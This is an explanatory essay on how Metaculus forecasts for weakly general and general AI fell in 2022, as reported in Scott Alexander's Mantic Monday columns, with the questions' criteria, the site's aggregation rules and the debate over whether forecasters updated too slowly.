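# Scott Alexander's "Mantic Monday" columns and the 2022 fall in Metaculus AGI forecasts

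## What exactly was Metaculus forecasting?

In April 2022, forecasters on the site Metaculus moved their expected date for the first "weakly general" artificial intelligence, meaning one piece of software that could pass four particular tests, from the early 2040s to 2033 in about two weeks. Scott Alexander reported the fall in *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), an instalment of the prediction-market column on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The date moved again in May after the AI laboratory DeepMind announced a system called Gato. Retellings often describe the forecast as one for "AGI", artificial general intelligence, which most people take to mean a machine that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Many accounts also confuse this question with another that was open on Metaculus at the time, which had harder tests and a later date.

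### Forecasts without a market

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started Metaculus in 2015. Anyone can register and say how likely an event is, or when it will happen. The site combines the answers and, once the outcome is clear, scores each forecaster for accuracy. In 2022 forecasters usually earned Metaculus points rather than money. Metaculus moved the points to "legacy" status in November 2023, when it introduced new scores and medals.

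Metaculus' *FAQ* explains that the site asks its users for probabilities directly and then combines them. Alexander treats it as a prediction market, which also turns many opinions into one number, but does so by having people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays one dollar sells for 30 cents, the traders are putting the chance at about 30 percent, and anyone who thinks the chance is higher can buy. Metaculus users don't buy shares or stake anything. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, they are motivated by leaderboards, tournament prizes and the wish to be right, much as Wikipedia editors are.

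Gaia Dempsey, then chief executive of Metaculus, went further in early 2023 in *Why I Reject the Comparison of Metaculus to Prediction Markets*. She argued that market bets are zero-sum and that large stakes tempt people to manipulate an outcome instead of predicting it. She also cited research in which forecasting platforms outperformed markets. Dempsey was defending her own product, and she acknowledged that Metaculus pays cash prizes in many of its tournaments. But she was right that the mechanisms differ, which matters most for questions about the distant future. If there had been a liquid market in AI dates, a trader who thought the 2040s far too late could have bought early dates in March 2022 and sold them at a profit a month later. A Metaculus forecaster with the same hunch gets a score only when the question resolves, and the weak question can stay open until 2200.

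### The weak question

The forecast that fell in April 2022 was for Anthony's (2020) question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, which Metaculus opened on 18 January 2020 as question 3479. Metaculus lists its author by first name only. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reprints the resolution criteria, which determine when the question is settled and with what answer. An early version of the text defined "an artificial general intelligence", but later versions say only "AI system". The system has to do four things that a typical college-educated person should find easy.

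The system must reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. In a Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was a yearly contest of this kind, and no program ever won the silver. *On the Loebner Silver Prize a Turing test*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the older format of the finals, which had four judges, four programs, four humans and four rounds, with 25 minutes of questioning in each round. A program had to fool half the judges to take silver. The post calls this the hardest of the four requirements because it is the only one in which the machine faces an opponent who can go after any weak point. Knowing too much can also count against a program. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku took bronze in 2018, remarked that a program that gives the exact population of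 Norway doesn't sound very human.

The contest had ended by 2020, so forecasters had to guess what an equivalent test would look like. Metaculus administrators said they would expect an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges.

The system must also score at least 90 percent on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as the Winogrande dataset. Each sentence in the challenge contains a pronoun that can be understood only with common sense. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the word "it" means the trophy, but replacing "big" with "small" makes it mean the suitcase. Another dataset is acceptable if people score at least 90 percent on it.

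The next test is the full mathematics section of an SAT, the American college admissions exam, from about 2015 to 2020. Working only from images of the pages, the system must reach the 75th percentile of that year's students, which was a score of 600 in 2016. The developers may train it on other mathematics problems but on fewer than ten SAT exams. Some copies of the question omit the ten-exam limit, so accounts of this test differ.

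Last, the system must learn to play *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1980s Atari game, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play. It gets the picture on the screen and the standard controls. The game is notorious among AI researchers because rewards are rare, so a program that learns by trial and error can play for a very long time before it gets any sign that it is on the right track.

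The system must also be "unified", meaning that its parts work together closely enough for it to, for example, explain how it solved an SAT question or name objects on the screen while it plays the game. This requirement is meant to rule out four specialist programs packaged together. It also means that the date being forecast is when the last of the four tests is passed, plus the time someone needs to combine all four abilities in one system and announce it publicly.

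Developers can settle the question by demonstrating such a system, or by stating credibly and confidently that an existing one meets the criteria. If people dispute the case, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The answer is then the date when someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, which could be well before the vote.

Alexander summarized this as "advanced stuff AI can't do yet", but not necessarily equal to a human in every way. That was a fair summary in April 2022, though critics have since complained that the tests measure the wrong thing.

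### The strong question

Matthew Barnett wrote Metaculus question 5121, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which opened in August 2020. An older title, still visible in the web address, included the phrase "stronger operationalization". Forecasters use "operationalization" to mean turning a vague idea into something people can check. The title drops "weakly", and the standard is also higher, because the tasks need only be ones that "at least some humans" can complete.

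Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the Metaculus question on a site where people trade with play money, gives a full version of the question's text. The Turing test lasts two hours, and participants can send images and audio as well as text. The judges are instructed to ask difficult questions that favour the human participants and to identify the machine. One success is enough if Metaculus administrators think the test was well designed.

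The system must also have general robotic abilities. Given suitable mechanical parts to control and instructions written for people, it has to be able to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent. The weak question doesn't require any robotic abilities, so a forecaster who expects chatbots to improve quickly and robots slowly could reasonably give the two questions very different dates.

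The two remaining tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of problems with known answers, built by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. On their question-and-answer dataset, which covers dozens of academic and professional subjects, the system must average 90 percent and score at least 75 percent in every subject. On the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, it must solve 90 percent, generating only one program for each.

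The "unified" clause is nearly identical to the one in the weak question, but the resolution rules differ slightly. As before, a demonstration or a credible statement from the developers is enough. Here, a majority vote of the question's author and two experts is also enough on its own, and Metaculus uses whichever of the three comes first.

| | Weak question (3479) | Strong question (5121) |
|---|---|---|
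| Opened | January 2020 | August 2020 |
| Author | Anthony | Matthew Barnett |
| Human yardstick | Easy for a typical college-educated person | Possible for at least some people |
| Conversation | Turing test of Loebner Silver type | Two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language and knowledge | 90% on a Winograd schema test | 90% average on academic questions, at least 75% in each subject |
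| Problem solving | 75th percentile on SAT mathematics | 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Remaining task | All 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play | Assembly of a model car |
| Role of the three-person vote | Rules on disputes | Can settle the question by itself |

The wording of the strong question has changed. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* holds a copy from 15 March 2026 that keeps the 90 percent average but drops the 75 percent floor. This makes the test easier, since a system can now make up for low scores in a few subjects with high scores in others. The question must also have been edited earlier, because it uses a question-and-answer dataset that Hendrycks and colleagues released in September 2020, a month after the question opened, and it refers to a "circa-2021" model car. Metaculus allows its administrators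 to edit a question at any time but tells them to take great care with the resolution terms once people have begun to forecast. Because of these edits, dates forecast in 2020 and 2026 are for slightly different things.

### How many forecasts become one date

Forecasters on both questions use sliders to draw a curve that spreads probability over possible dates, rather than entering a single year. They can blend up to five curves, for instance to allow for either an early breakthrough or a long stall. Metaculus combines everyone's curves into one and displays its median, the date that splits the probability in half, as the community prediction. A community prediction of 2033 therefore meant an even chance of success before some point in 2033.

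The spread can be wide. In July 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a median of 2 May 2027 from 1,663 forecasters. The interquartile range, which holds the middle half of the probability, ran from 28 December 2025 to 9 May 2030, extending further after the median than before it. The forecast also gave a 1.5 percent chance that no such system would be devised before 2200.

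Recent forecasts count for more in the community prediction. Metaculus keeps only the latest forecast from each person, numbers them from the oldest (1) to the newest (n), and gives forecast k a weight proportional to e^√k. Its rule of thumb is that on a question with n forecasters, about √n of them have to forecast or update before the community prediction changes substantially. This rule was already in force at the time of the fall. A commenter quoted it in April 2022 under the LessWrong post *[RETRACTED] It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* and applied it to an AGI question with 298 forecasters. Since √298 is about 17.3, 18 new forecasts should be enough to change the prediction substantially, and on a popular question those can arrive within days.

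The formula bears out the rule that 18 people out of 298 are enough to matter. The newest 18 forecasts are 6 percent of the total but have about 43 percent of the weight. A forecast a hundred places behind the newest has about 4 percent of its weight, and the oldest has less than a ten-millionth. Suppose that the 280 older forecasts each give a 30 percent chance that AI will pass the tests by some date, and that 18 new ones give 70 percent. A plain average would rise from 30 to 32 percent, but the weighted average would rise to 47 percent, which would put the median close to that date.

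The number can also move without anybody changing their mind. Metaculus gives an example with a yes-or-no question. Alex says 80 percent and Bailey says 60, so the community prediction is 70. When Cedar joins on the second day at 20 percent, the prediction drops to 60. When Bailey later withdraws, it drops to 50. Forecasters call this a composition effect, meaning that the combined figure changed because different people were forecasting. Readers who see only the headline date can't distinguish it from a real change of opinion.

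Metaculus designed the weighting to reflect large shifts in opinion while limiting the influence of outliers, and a study by one of its employees suggests that it mostly does. The study, *Analysing individual contributions to the Metaculus*, published in Metaculus Journal, recalculated past community predictions with each forecaster left out in turn and compared the Brier scores, which measure the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome. More than 90 percent of individual contributions changed the score by no more than 2 percent, but one person could sometimes shift it by 5 to 10 percent, even on questions with over a hundred forecasters. The employee called the recency-weighted median "a bit jumpy" but also "genuinely hard to beat". Brier scores apply to yes-or-no questions, so these figures are only a rough guide to how forecasts of a date behave.

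Repeating the current community prediction also had a surprisingly large effect, probably because it makes the prediction slower to change afterwards. Metaculus hides the community prediction for a while when a question first opens, so that the earliest guesses don't anchor later ones. The weak question had been open for more than two years by April 2022, so anyone who came to forecast on it could see the community's predicted date before entering their own.

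## What did the columns report, and how far did the dates move?

Mantic Monday was an occasional column in which Alexander went through the latest numbers from prediction markets and forecasting sites ("mantic" means "to do with prophecy"). He originally intended it as a roundup of market news, according to a line quoted in an unofficial archive's entry on *Mantic Mondays*.

### The item of 18 April

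The column of 18 April 2022 opens with the war in Ukraine, then compares two estimates of the risk of nuclear war under the heading "Nuclear Risk Update". The next heading, "AI Risk 'Update'", has quotation marks around the last word. Forecasters use "update" to mean a change of mind in response to evidence, and Alexander wasn't sure that this was one.

Alexander wrote that the date for the weak question had drifted around the 2040s for about a year, and then "last week it plummeted to 2033". He didn't want to exaggerate the move, because the date had also stood at 2033 in 2020, but it was still the sharpest correction in the question's two-year history.

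Alexander noted that the drop coincided with three announcements from late March and early April. DALL-E 2, a program from OpenAI, produced detailed and often realistic pictures from written descriptions. PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), showed that making models larger still improved them, particularly on problems that take several steps of reasoning. Chinchilla, from DeepMind, showed that developers had been making their models too big for the amount of text they trained them on. It had 70 billion parameters and beat a DeepMind model four times its size that had taken the same computing power to train, because it had learned from more than four times as much text. Alexander also mentioned a paper on "Socratic Models", which combines existing models by having them exchange written messages, but he hadn't looked at it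 yet.

Alexander asked whether these advances were game-changers or progress at the usual rate. They seemed to him no bigger than the original DALL-E or GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, though he added that he was no expert. He found the size of the response odd. A few weeks of news had cut the expected wait from 20 years to 10, yet he felt there had been four or five equally exciting developments in the past decade. The arithmetic supports him, since if each of five developments had halved the wait, 40 years would have shrunk to 15 months.

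However, DALL-E 2 gave forecasters little direct reason to move, because none of the question's four tests involves drawing. PaLM had more bearing on the common-sense and mathematics tests. Chinchilla mattered mainly because it implied that laboratories could get better models without buying more computing power. None of the three systems played *Montezuma's Revenge*, the game used in one of the other tests.

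Alexander's other explanation was that forecasters had become alarmed. Many of the people who forecast AI on Metaculus read LessWrong, where Eliezer Yudkowsky had posted *MIRI Announces New "Death With Dignity" Strategy* on 1 April. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and had spent his career trying to prevent dangerous AI. He wrote that he was extremely pessimistic, expected such an AI fairly soon and thought it would probably kill everyone. The date made some people wonder whether he was joking. Astral Codex Ten readers who knew his work mostly thought he meant it, and that April Fools' Day gave anyone who found the post too upsetting an excuse to dismiss it.

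Alexander thought the post contained nothing new about timelines, but that its emotional framing affected people much more than earlier warnings had. On that view, if the post moved the date, it did so without giving forecasters new evidence. He called this possibility an information cascade, in which people adopt a view because others hold it, so their agreement adds little evidence. He admitted to being "kind of panicky" himself, and pointed out that other groups of alignment researchers were more optimistic. He wrote that he didn't know whether that sort of mood moved forecasting tournaments.

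His one precedent was an earlier debate on LessWrong between Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano over how suddenly AI would take off, which had moved a related Metaculus question by a few percent. On 10 April, forecasters on the weak question put a little over 25 percent of the probability before 2030 and about 50 percent before 2037, according to *AI safety and timelines*, an essay submitted to a contest on Metaculus. That is roughly three and a half percentage points for each year in between, so a shift of a few points would have moved the median by about one year rather than ten.

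Alexander didn't mention the strong question. Nor does he seem to have posted the column on LessWrong, although Alexander has crossposted other pieces there.

### The dates for the weak question

The fall was more gradual than Alexander's "last week" suggests. The median dropped from 2043 to 2037 while the contest essay was being written. That was more than half of the fall to 2033, and it had happened by 10 April, the day before the week Alexander meant. The essay suggested that "perhaps" a run of impressive news was responsible, and listed Socratic Models, DALL-E 2, PaLM and a Google robotics project called SayCan, but not Chinchilla. The median on a companion question, about how long the step from the first AGI to superintelligence would take, also fell, from 7.15 months to 5.95.

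*6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported that the forecast date was 2036 on 12 April. Greg Colbourn commented that it had been as early as 2032 in August 2020 and as late as 2047 in October 2021. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human like AI by 2026* gives a still later date, 2050, for early 2020.

Bill Benzon read Alexander's column the day after it came out and began checking the question himself, adding the results to a blog post, New Savanna's *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022). At about 2 pm on 19 April, the forecast date was November 2032. By 4:42 pm it had moved five months earlier, to 14 June 2032. It was 6 February 2032 the next morning and 30 January the morning after that, so the fall had nearly stopped.

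| Date of reading | Community prediction | Approximate wait | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | 30 years | The Decoder |
| August 2020 | 2032 | 12 years | Commenter replying to Leong |
| October 2021 | 2047 | 26 years | Commenter replying to Leong |
| Shortly before 10 April 2022 | 2043 | 21 years | Metaculus |
| 10 April 2022 | 2037 | 15 years | Metaculus |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | 14 years | Leong |
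| 18 April 2022 | 2033 | 11 years | Astral Codex Ten |
| 19 April 2022, 2 pm | November 2032 | 11 years | New Savanna |
| 21 April 2022 | 30 January 2032 | 10 years | New Savanna |
| 19 June 2022 | 9 January 2029 | 7 years | New Savanna |

If The Decoder's figure is right, the date fell by 18 years between early 2020 and August 2020, which is more than it fell in April 2022. The earlier fall is probably less meaningful, because a new question has few forecasters and its forecast moves easily. The April 2022 fall, Alexander's "sharpest correction", was unusually fast, but it returned the forecast to a date it had already reached and then moved away from.

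Benzon took no readings between 21 April and 19 June, and in that gap the date moved three years closer. DeepMind announced Gato on 12 May. Gato was a single neural network trained on about 600 tasks. It could play Atari games, caption pictures, hold basic conversations and stack blocks with a real robot arm. After ten further examples of a stacking task it did as well as a specialist program, and after a hundred or a thousand it did better. At least one forecaster on the weak question changed their forecast sharply because of Gato, but Benzon's readings are too far apart to separate its effect from that of other events that spring. The date then settled for a while. Benzon found 5 March 2029 on 22 June and 21 March 2029 on 3 July.

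The Metaculus question is about when one system will pass four tests, but writers readily gave the forecast other meanings. Leong and the contest essay both called that "the first AGI". Benzon wrote that "the apocalypse" had moved to November 2032, though the question doesn't cover the end of the world. He was joking, and said that he didn't worry about rogue AI.

Another Metaculus question shows how unexpected these dates were. Metaculus' *As of July 1 2022 when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020) opened in July 2020 and asked people to predict what date a selected group of forecasters would give two years later. It presumably refers to the weak question, since the strong one didn't open until August. The 81 people who answered had a median of May 2035, with half the probability between May 2031 and October 2040. The top forecasters' actual answer was June 2030, before that range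 began. Their date was still more than a year later than the one Benzon found for the whole community two days after the July 2022 deadline.

### The strong question

Nobody seems to have kept a similar log for the strong question, and there are no reliable month-by-month dates for it from April to June 2022. Its general course is clearer from a plot of its predictions over time, which commenters discussed under a 2023 LessWrong post, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*. One saw an upside-down V, with the date moving later through 2021 and then dropping "like a stone". Another saw one steep fall in early 2022 followed by a flat or slowly declining stretch, with too much noise to identify the month of the turning point.

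The forecast dates for the two questions probably moved earlier at around the same time, but they remained about twelve years apart. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an analysis of a forecasting tournament, gives the dates on 31 October 2022 as 2028 for the weak question and 2040 for the strong one. Anyone who reported in 2022 that Metaculus expected "AGI" before 2030 was citing the weak question, which set easier tests.

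### The columns of May and June

Alexander's next column, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 5/9/22* (2022), came out three days before Gato and has no item on AGI. Most of it covers abortion law and a general defence of prediction markets. Alexander argued that if somebody consistently beat a market, other people would notice and get rich by betting on that person's opinions, which would correct the price. He also described an apparent attempt at manipulation on the play-money site Manifold. Somebody seemed to have spent about $3,500 of real money to raise the market's probability that the next administrator of his blog's Discord chat group would be a woman. Alexander thought 10 percent was about right. The price jumped towards 100 percent several times, but other traders bet it back down each time, and it settled near 10 percent.

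That defence doesn't address the worry he raised in April. Nobody could bet against the crowd on the weak question, so a cascade there could last until the forecasters changed their minds.

Alexander didn't return to the weak question in his Astral Codex Ten column of 14 June, a month after Gato, although the forecast date was by then probably close to the January 2029 that Benzon found five days later. He did include a different Metaculus question, on whether experts will judge that "all" or "most" of the first AGI is based on deep learning (the training of large neural networks, as in all the systems described above). Alexander thought the forecast supported his side of a recent debate with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning. Marcus had declined to give a clear estimate because he doubted that anyone could measure "most".

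### The Musk–Marcus bet

The column also covered a bet that Marcus had offered Elon Musk. Musk had tweeted in late May that he expected AGI by 2029, and Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet him $100,000 that he was wrong. Others matched the money, and within days Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) raised the offer to $500,000 in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong about*. Musk would win if AI could do at least three of five things in 2029: follow a film and explain what is going on in it, do the same for a novel, work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, and turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Marcus added in 2024 that a single system would have to do all three. Matthew Barnett, who wrote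 the strong question, put the tasks on Metaculus, and Alexander read the results as "probably Musk", though Musk hadn't accepted the bet.

Some Astral Codex Ten readers thought the tasks were absurdly hard. One wrote that very few people could do all five and guessed that fewer than half could do even three. Others defended Marcus's caution about novels. Alexander had mentioned that LaMDA, a Google chatbot, could already discuss *Les Misérables*, but one reader pointed out that its answer fitted the musical better than the book. In the musical, a foreman harasses Fantine and cruelly dismisses her, whereas in the book a woman dismisses her with fifty francs and Fantine accepts the decision as just. The example shows why it matters whether a system is reading a new novel or repeating what people have written about a famous one.

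Forecasters became more confident over time. A later forecast on the page for Barnett, *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*, gave AI a 96 percent chance of managing at least three of the tasks before 2030. Forecasters gave the cooking task only 27 percent, compared with 88 for the coding task and 83 for the proof task, but Musk's side could win without it. In December 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on a harder bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which reuses the coding and proof tasks. To win, Brundage needs AI to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. In *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 Metaculus forecasters gave him a 17 percent chance.

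In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus looked back on 2025 and judged that no system had done more than four of those ten tasks, and that perhaps none had done any. AI has improved a great deal since then, and by late 2026 it was writing long programs and producing machine-checked proofs. Whether it had done the code and proof tasks would therefore depend largely on how strictly a judge read "bug-free" and "arbitrary".

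## Why did the date fall, and should forecasters have moved sooner?

The date on the weak question may have fallen in April 2022 because forecasters learned something, because different people started forecasting, or because forecasters alarmed one another. More than one of these could be true, since people who had read the new papers could also have gone to Metaculus after a frightening week on LessWrong. The fall also started an argument about whether it had come too late, because Yudkowsky thought good forecasters would have changed their forecasts years before.

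### New evidence

David Johnston, who forecast on the weak question, gave the clearest account of changing his mind. In a comment on Jotto999's LessWrong essay *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), he wrote that his forecast was 2034 when the community's was 2042, and that he moved it to 2026 on the news of Gato.

Johnston had doubted researchers' interest more than AI's capabilities. The question requires one system to handle both language and a video game, and he thought this combination might never become an exciting area of research. In that case, AI would be capable of passing the tests long before anyone built a system that did. Gato combined the two, so he stopped expecting a long delay.

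On this kind of reasoning, one announcement can justify moving a forecast by eight years. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that somebody will combine the abilities soon and that nobody will bother for decades. The forecast date will be somewhere in between, and it will jump when the forecaster learns which is right. Ryan Carey had commented on Leong's post of 12 April that the four tasks were "already almost solved". If so, much of the remaining uncertainty was about whether anyone would combine the abilities.

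DeepMind announced Gato on 12 May, so it can't explain a fall in April. Leong attributed that fall to recent papers. Greg Colbourn asked whether forecasters had pushed the date back in 2021 because OpenAI hadn't announced GPT-4, the successor to GPT-3, and had then brought it forward because they saw PaLM as equivalent to GPT-4. This would explain both changes, but Colbourn was guessing, and nobody in that discussion said PaLM had changed their own forecast.

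### New forecasters

The economist Basil Halperin wanted to know whether existing forecasters had changed their predictions or new forecasters with earlier dates had joined. He found that the number of forecasters had risen from 284 to 354 in a month.

Under Metaculus' square-root rule, about 17 new forecasts are enough to substantially change a community prediction that already has 284. There were 70 newcomers, about four times that number. If their forecasts were the 70 most recent, they had about seven-eighths of the total weight. This is the most they could have had, because existing forecasters regain their weight when they update.

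The newcomers could therefore have moved the median by themselves, but the count doesn't prove that they did. They would have had little effect if their dates had resembled everyone else's, and the existing forecasters may have changed their forecasts too. Separating the two effects would require comparing the same 284 people's forecasts in March and April, but Halperin had only the totals.

He added that the distinction wouldn't matter in a real-money market, where a newcomer's bet is as informative as an existing trader's change of mind. But on Metaculus, people who disagree with the newcomers lose influence unless they enter their forecasts again.

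### Alarm

A commenter called AllAmericanBreakfast noticed that about 60 of the forecasters had joined within a few days, and attributed this to hype about the papers, panic on LessWrong and publicity from Slate Star Codex, Alexander's previous blog. Alexander's column on the fall can't have been the cause, as it came out six days later, when the date had already reached 2033.

The commenter AllAmericanBreakfast was unsure whether the newcomers had thought carefully or were following the crowd. The question was about the distant future, no money was at stake, and a forecast could signal which group somebody belonged to. Under those conditions, AllAmericanBreakfast wrote, "I frankly just don't know what to think."

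Johnston commented that he tends to "defer somewhat to the community", which hints at how a cascade could work. If many people do that, newcomers can pull the median earlier, existing forecasters can follow it, and the date will fall further without anybody having learned anything more. But this is only one person's remark, and he gave Gato as the main reason for changing his own forecast.

The forecast on the strong question may have started falling before April. One LessWrong commenter who later studied its plot put the turning point at about December 2021, before DALL-E 2, PaLM, Chinchilla and Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" post, but couldn't think of a pivotal event that month. Another suggested that researchers were beginning to notice chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. If December is right, neither the April papers nor the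 April panic started that decline. But the month is uncertain, and the forecast on the weak question did fall steeply in April.

Of the three explanations, the arrival of new forecasters has the best evidence for April, and it is large enough to account for the whole fall. It doesn't explain why they came or show whether they knew anything the existing forecasters didn't.

### Yudkowsky's complaint

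On 18 April, the day of Alexander's column, Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that being a slightly better Bayesian means spending your life "watching others slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" after getting there six years earlier. A better Bayesian here is someone who revises beliefs more nearly as probability theory requires. He also wondered whether Metaculus users would give saner answers if asked to predict what the forecast date would be three years later.

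He returned to the subject on 12 May, after Gato. He wrote that other people needed strange inputs "instead of the empty string" to reach conclusions they could have worked out earlier. In programming, an empty string is text with no characters, so he meant that they shouldn't have needed any news. He added, "I didn't update off this."

The LessWrong writer Zack M. Davis suggested that the 2016 victory of DeepMind's AlphaGo over one of the world's best Go players may have convinced Yudkowsky that deep learning works. On this interpretation, Metaculus forecasters needed DALL-E 2, PaLM and Gato to reach the same conclusion six years later, in 2022.

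Jotto999, whom Sempere (2022) describes in *Forecasting Newsletter* as an experienced Metaculus forecaster, replied to Yudkowsky on 20 May. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* compares Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who always warns of a recession, never says when, and takes credit whenever the market falls. Jotto999 argued that to earn a reputation, forecasters must record their forecasts in advance, give probabilities, word questions so that people will agree on the outcome, and do this often enough to rule out luck. Yudkowsky hadn't entered a forecast on the question he was mocking.

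Yudkowsky had come closest to giving a date when he wrote that his behaviour seemed to imply a median for AGI "well before 2050". That fits 2033 and, on a generous reading, 2043, so it doesn't show that he was ahead of Metaculus by any particular amount. He had explained that he avoided naming years because he thought it harmed clear thinking, feared that his stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions, and worried about the effect on people's mental health. Jotto999 replied that people get better at stating probabilities with practice, and that Yudkowsky had shown no such restraint in telling people they were doomed.

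Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, thought Jotto999 had overstated what Yudkowsky claimed. Kokotajlo also believed that he was right about AGI and Metaculus was wrong, and he argued that believing this isn't the same as boasting of a track record. Jotto999 accepted part of the criticism and changed "claimed" to "implied" in the essay. Kokotajlo also defended the narrower charge that Metaculus had moved late, since Gato only "put together components that were already published". He still found Yudkowsky obnoxious, and thought it reasonable for outsiders to trust Metaculus over Yudkowsky or himself.

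Johnston described his own update in a reply to Kokotajlo, and his answer is a good one for the weak question. The components were public, but the date also depended on whether somebody would assemble them. Kokotajlo's criticism is stronger against anyone who was surprised by what Gato showed AI could do.

Yudkowsky joined the discussion and argued that his April question about the forecast three years on had implied that Metaculus would move again, and that within a month it had. He called this a successful advance prediction, "if something of a meta one", and scolded Jotto999 for leaving it out. Eli Tyre pointed out that if the date hadn't moved, Yudkowsky could have said that he was only asking a question, though more likely everyone would have forgotten about it.

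Christiano and Yudkowsky had one relevant bet on record. Christiano gave AI an 8 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it 16 percent. Christiano calculated that a win would be one bit of evidence for Yudkowsky, enough to double the odds in his favour, and that a failure would be about an eighth of a bit against him. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025, which helps Yudkowsky's case, but only by that one bit.

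A commenter called artifex made the strongest objection, arguing that even if Yudkowsky's question counted as a prediction, most Metaculus forecasters would have predicted the same, because the date moved so much. Artifex gave an 80 percent chance that the date on "the general AI question" would move five years earlier at some point in the next three years, and an 85 percent chance that it would move five years later. Both happened. The date was 28 June 2036 at one point in July 2022, 30 July 2043 in September, and 13 March 2038 when artifex reported back.

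Those dates fit only the strong question, since the weak one stood at 2029 in early July and 2028 at the end of October. Jotto999 had said Yudkowsky's first jibe was about a weak-AGI question, so the people in this argument weren't all looking at the same forecast. The rise to 2043 also counts against the idea that the crowd was slowly moving toward the view Yudkowsky had always held. It is hard to think of an AI setback that summer that would have justified adding seven years.

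But artifex agreed with Yudkowsky that Metaculus dates sometimes move predictably. According to artifex, this happens because the forecasters are volunteers with thousands of questions to keep up to date, and only 601 of them had ever earned more than 1,000 points. Finding a neglected forecast is easy, so winning a Metaculus tournament would be better evidence of skill.

### When a forecast can drift

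Yudkowsky's complaint draws on a real rule of probability. Somebody who gives an event a 60 percent chance today, and knows that they will give it 70 percent tomorrow whatever happens, should give it 70 percent now. More generally, today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities the person might hold later, weighted by how likely each of them is:

P(now) = E[P(later)]

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) explains that a rational forecast can be more likely to move in one direction than the other, as long as the average change is zero. Many small steps in one direction can balance a few large ones in the other.

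His example is a forecaster who in January 2022 gives Emmanuel Macron a 60 percent chance of re-election as French president. If Macron is the favourite, the next piece of news will probably be good for him. Suppose good news raises the forecast to 63 percent and bad news, being more surprising, lowers it to 54. If good news is twice as likely as bad, the average stays at 60, but the forecaster expects to move up two times out of three. A record of the forecasts will therefore often show a steady climb.

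Deadlines have a similar effect. A commenter on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* imagined rolling a ten-sided die once a day for ten days and forecasting whether a zero will come up. The chance is about 65 percent at the start, 61 after one roll without a zero, 41 after five and 0 after ten. Each day without a zero lowers the forecast, and a zero raises it to 100 percent.

Five weeks before he wrote about the AI date, Alexander had made the mistake that Lewis describes. In *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022), he puzzled over a Metaculus forecast of whether Kyiv would fall to Russia by April. It had dropped from 69 to 14 percent in two weeks, falling almost every day. He wrote that efficient markets should never have predictable patterns, and wondered whether Metaculus was averaging in too many old forecasts. But Polymarket, where people bet real money, showed a similar decline. After readers corrected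 him, he added a note quoting one who compared the forecast to the chance that a radioactive atom will decay before a deadline. The reader wrote that forecasts can have "story arcs" as long as the expected change is zero.

The weak question asks for a date and has no near deadline, but Lewis argues that drift is common there too. Forecasts of when something will happen usually have a long tail of late dates, so most evidence moves the average towards the most likely date, while occasionally something moves it much later.

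The rule that forecasts mustn't drift on average applies to the probability that AI will pass the tests by a particular year, but not to the median date that Metaculus displays. A forecaster might give a 40 percent chance that AI will pass in 2030 and a 60 percent chance that it will pass in 2060, which makes the median 2060. Once the forecaster learns which date is right, the median will either drop to 2030 or stay at 2060, and the probability-weighted average of those outcomes is 2048. The forecaster can therefore expect the median to move 12 years earlier on average without having made any error.

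Each year without success pushes the forecast later by ruling out the earliest dates. If the chance of success is the same every year, the median moves one year later per year. The forecast on the weak question did drift later and then fall suddenly, much as this model would suggest. But in the 14 months from August 2020 to October 2021, it moved 15 years later, far more than the passing of time could justify.

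Lewis also explains why a crowd's movement towards somebody's view proves little. Suppose a well-calibrated crowd gives each of ten events a 90 percent chance, an overconfident forecaster gives each 99 percent, and nine of them happen. The crowd will have moved towards the forecaster's view nine times out of ten, but the forecaster will still have the worse Brier score, 0.196 against 0.180 when summed over both outcomes. One reader replied that predictable movement is still some evidence of slow updating, because slow updating is a common fault, and guessed that it should shift the odds by about two to one. That seems fair, though the reader admitted making up the number.

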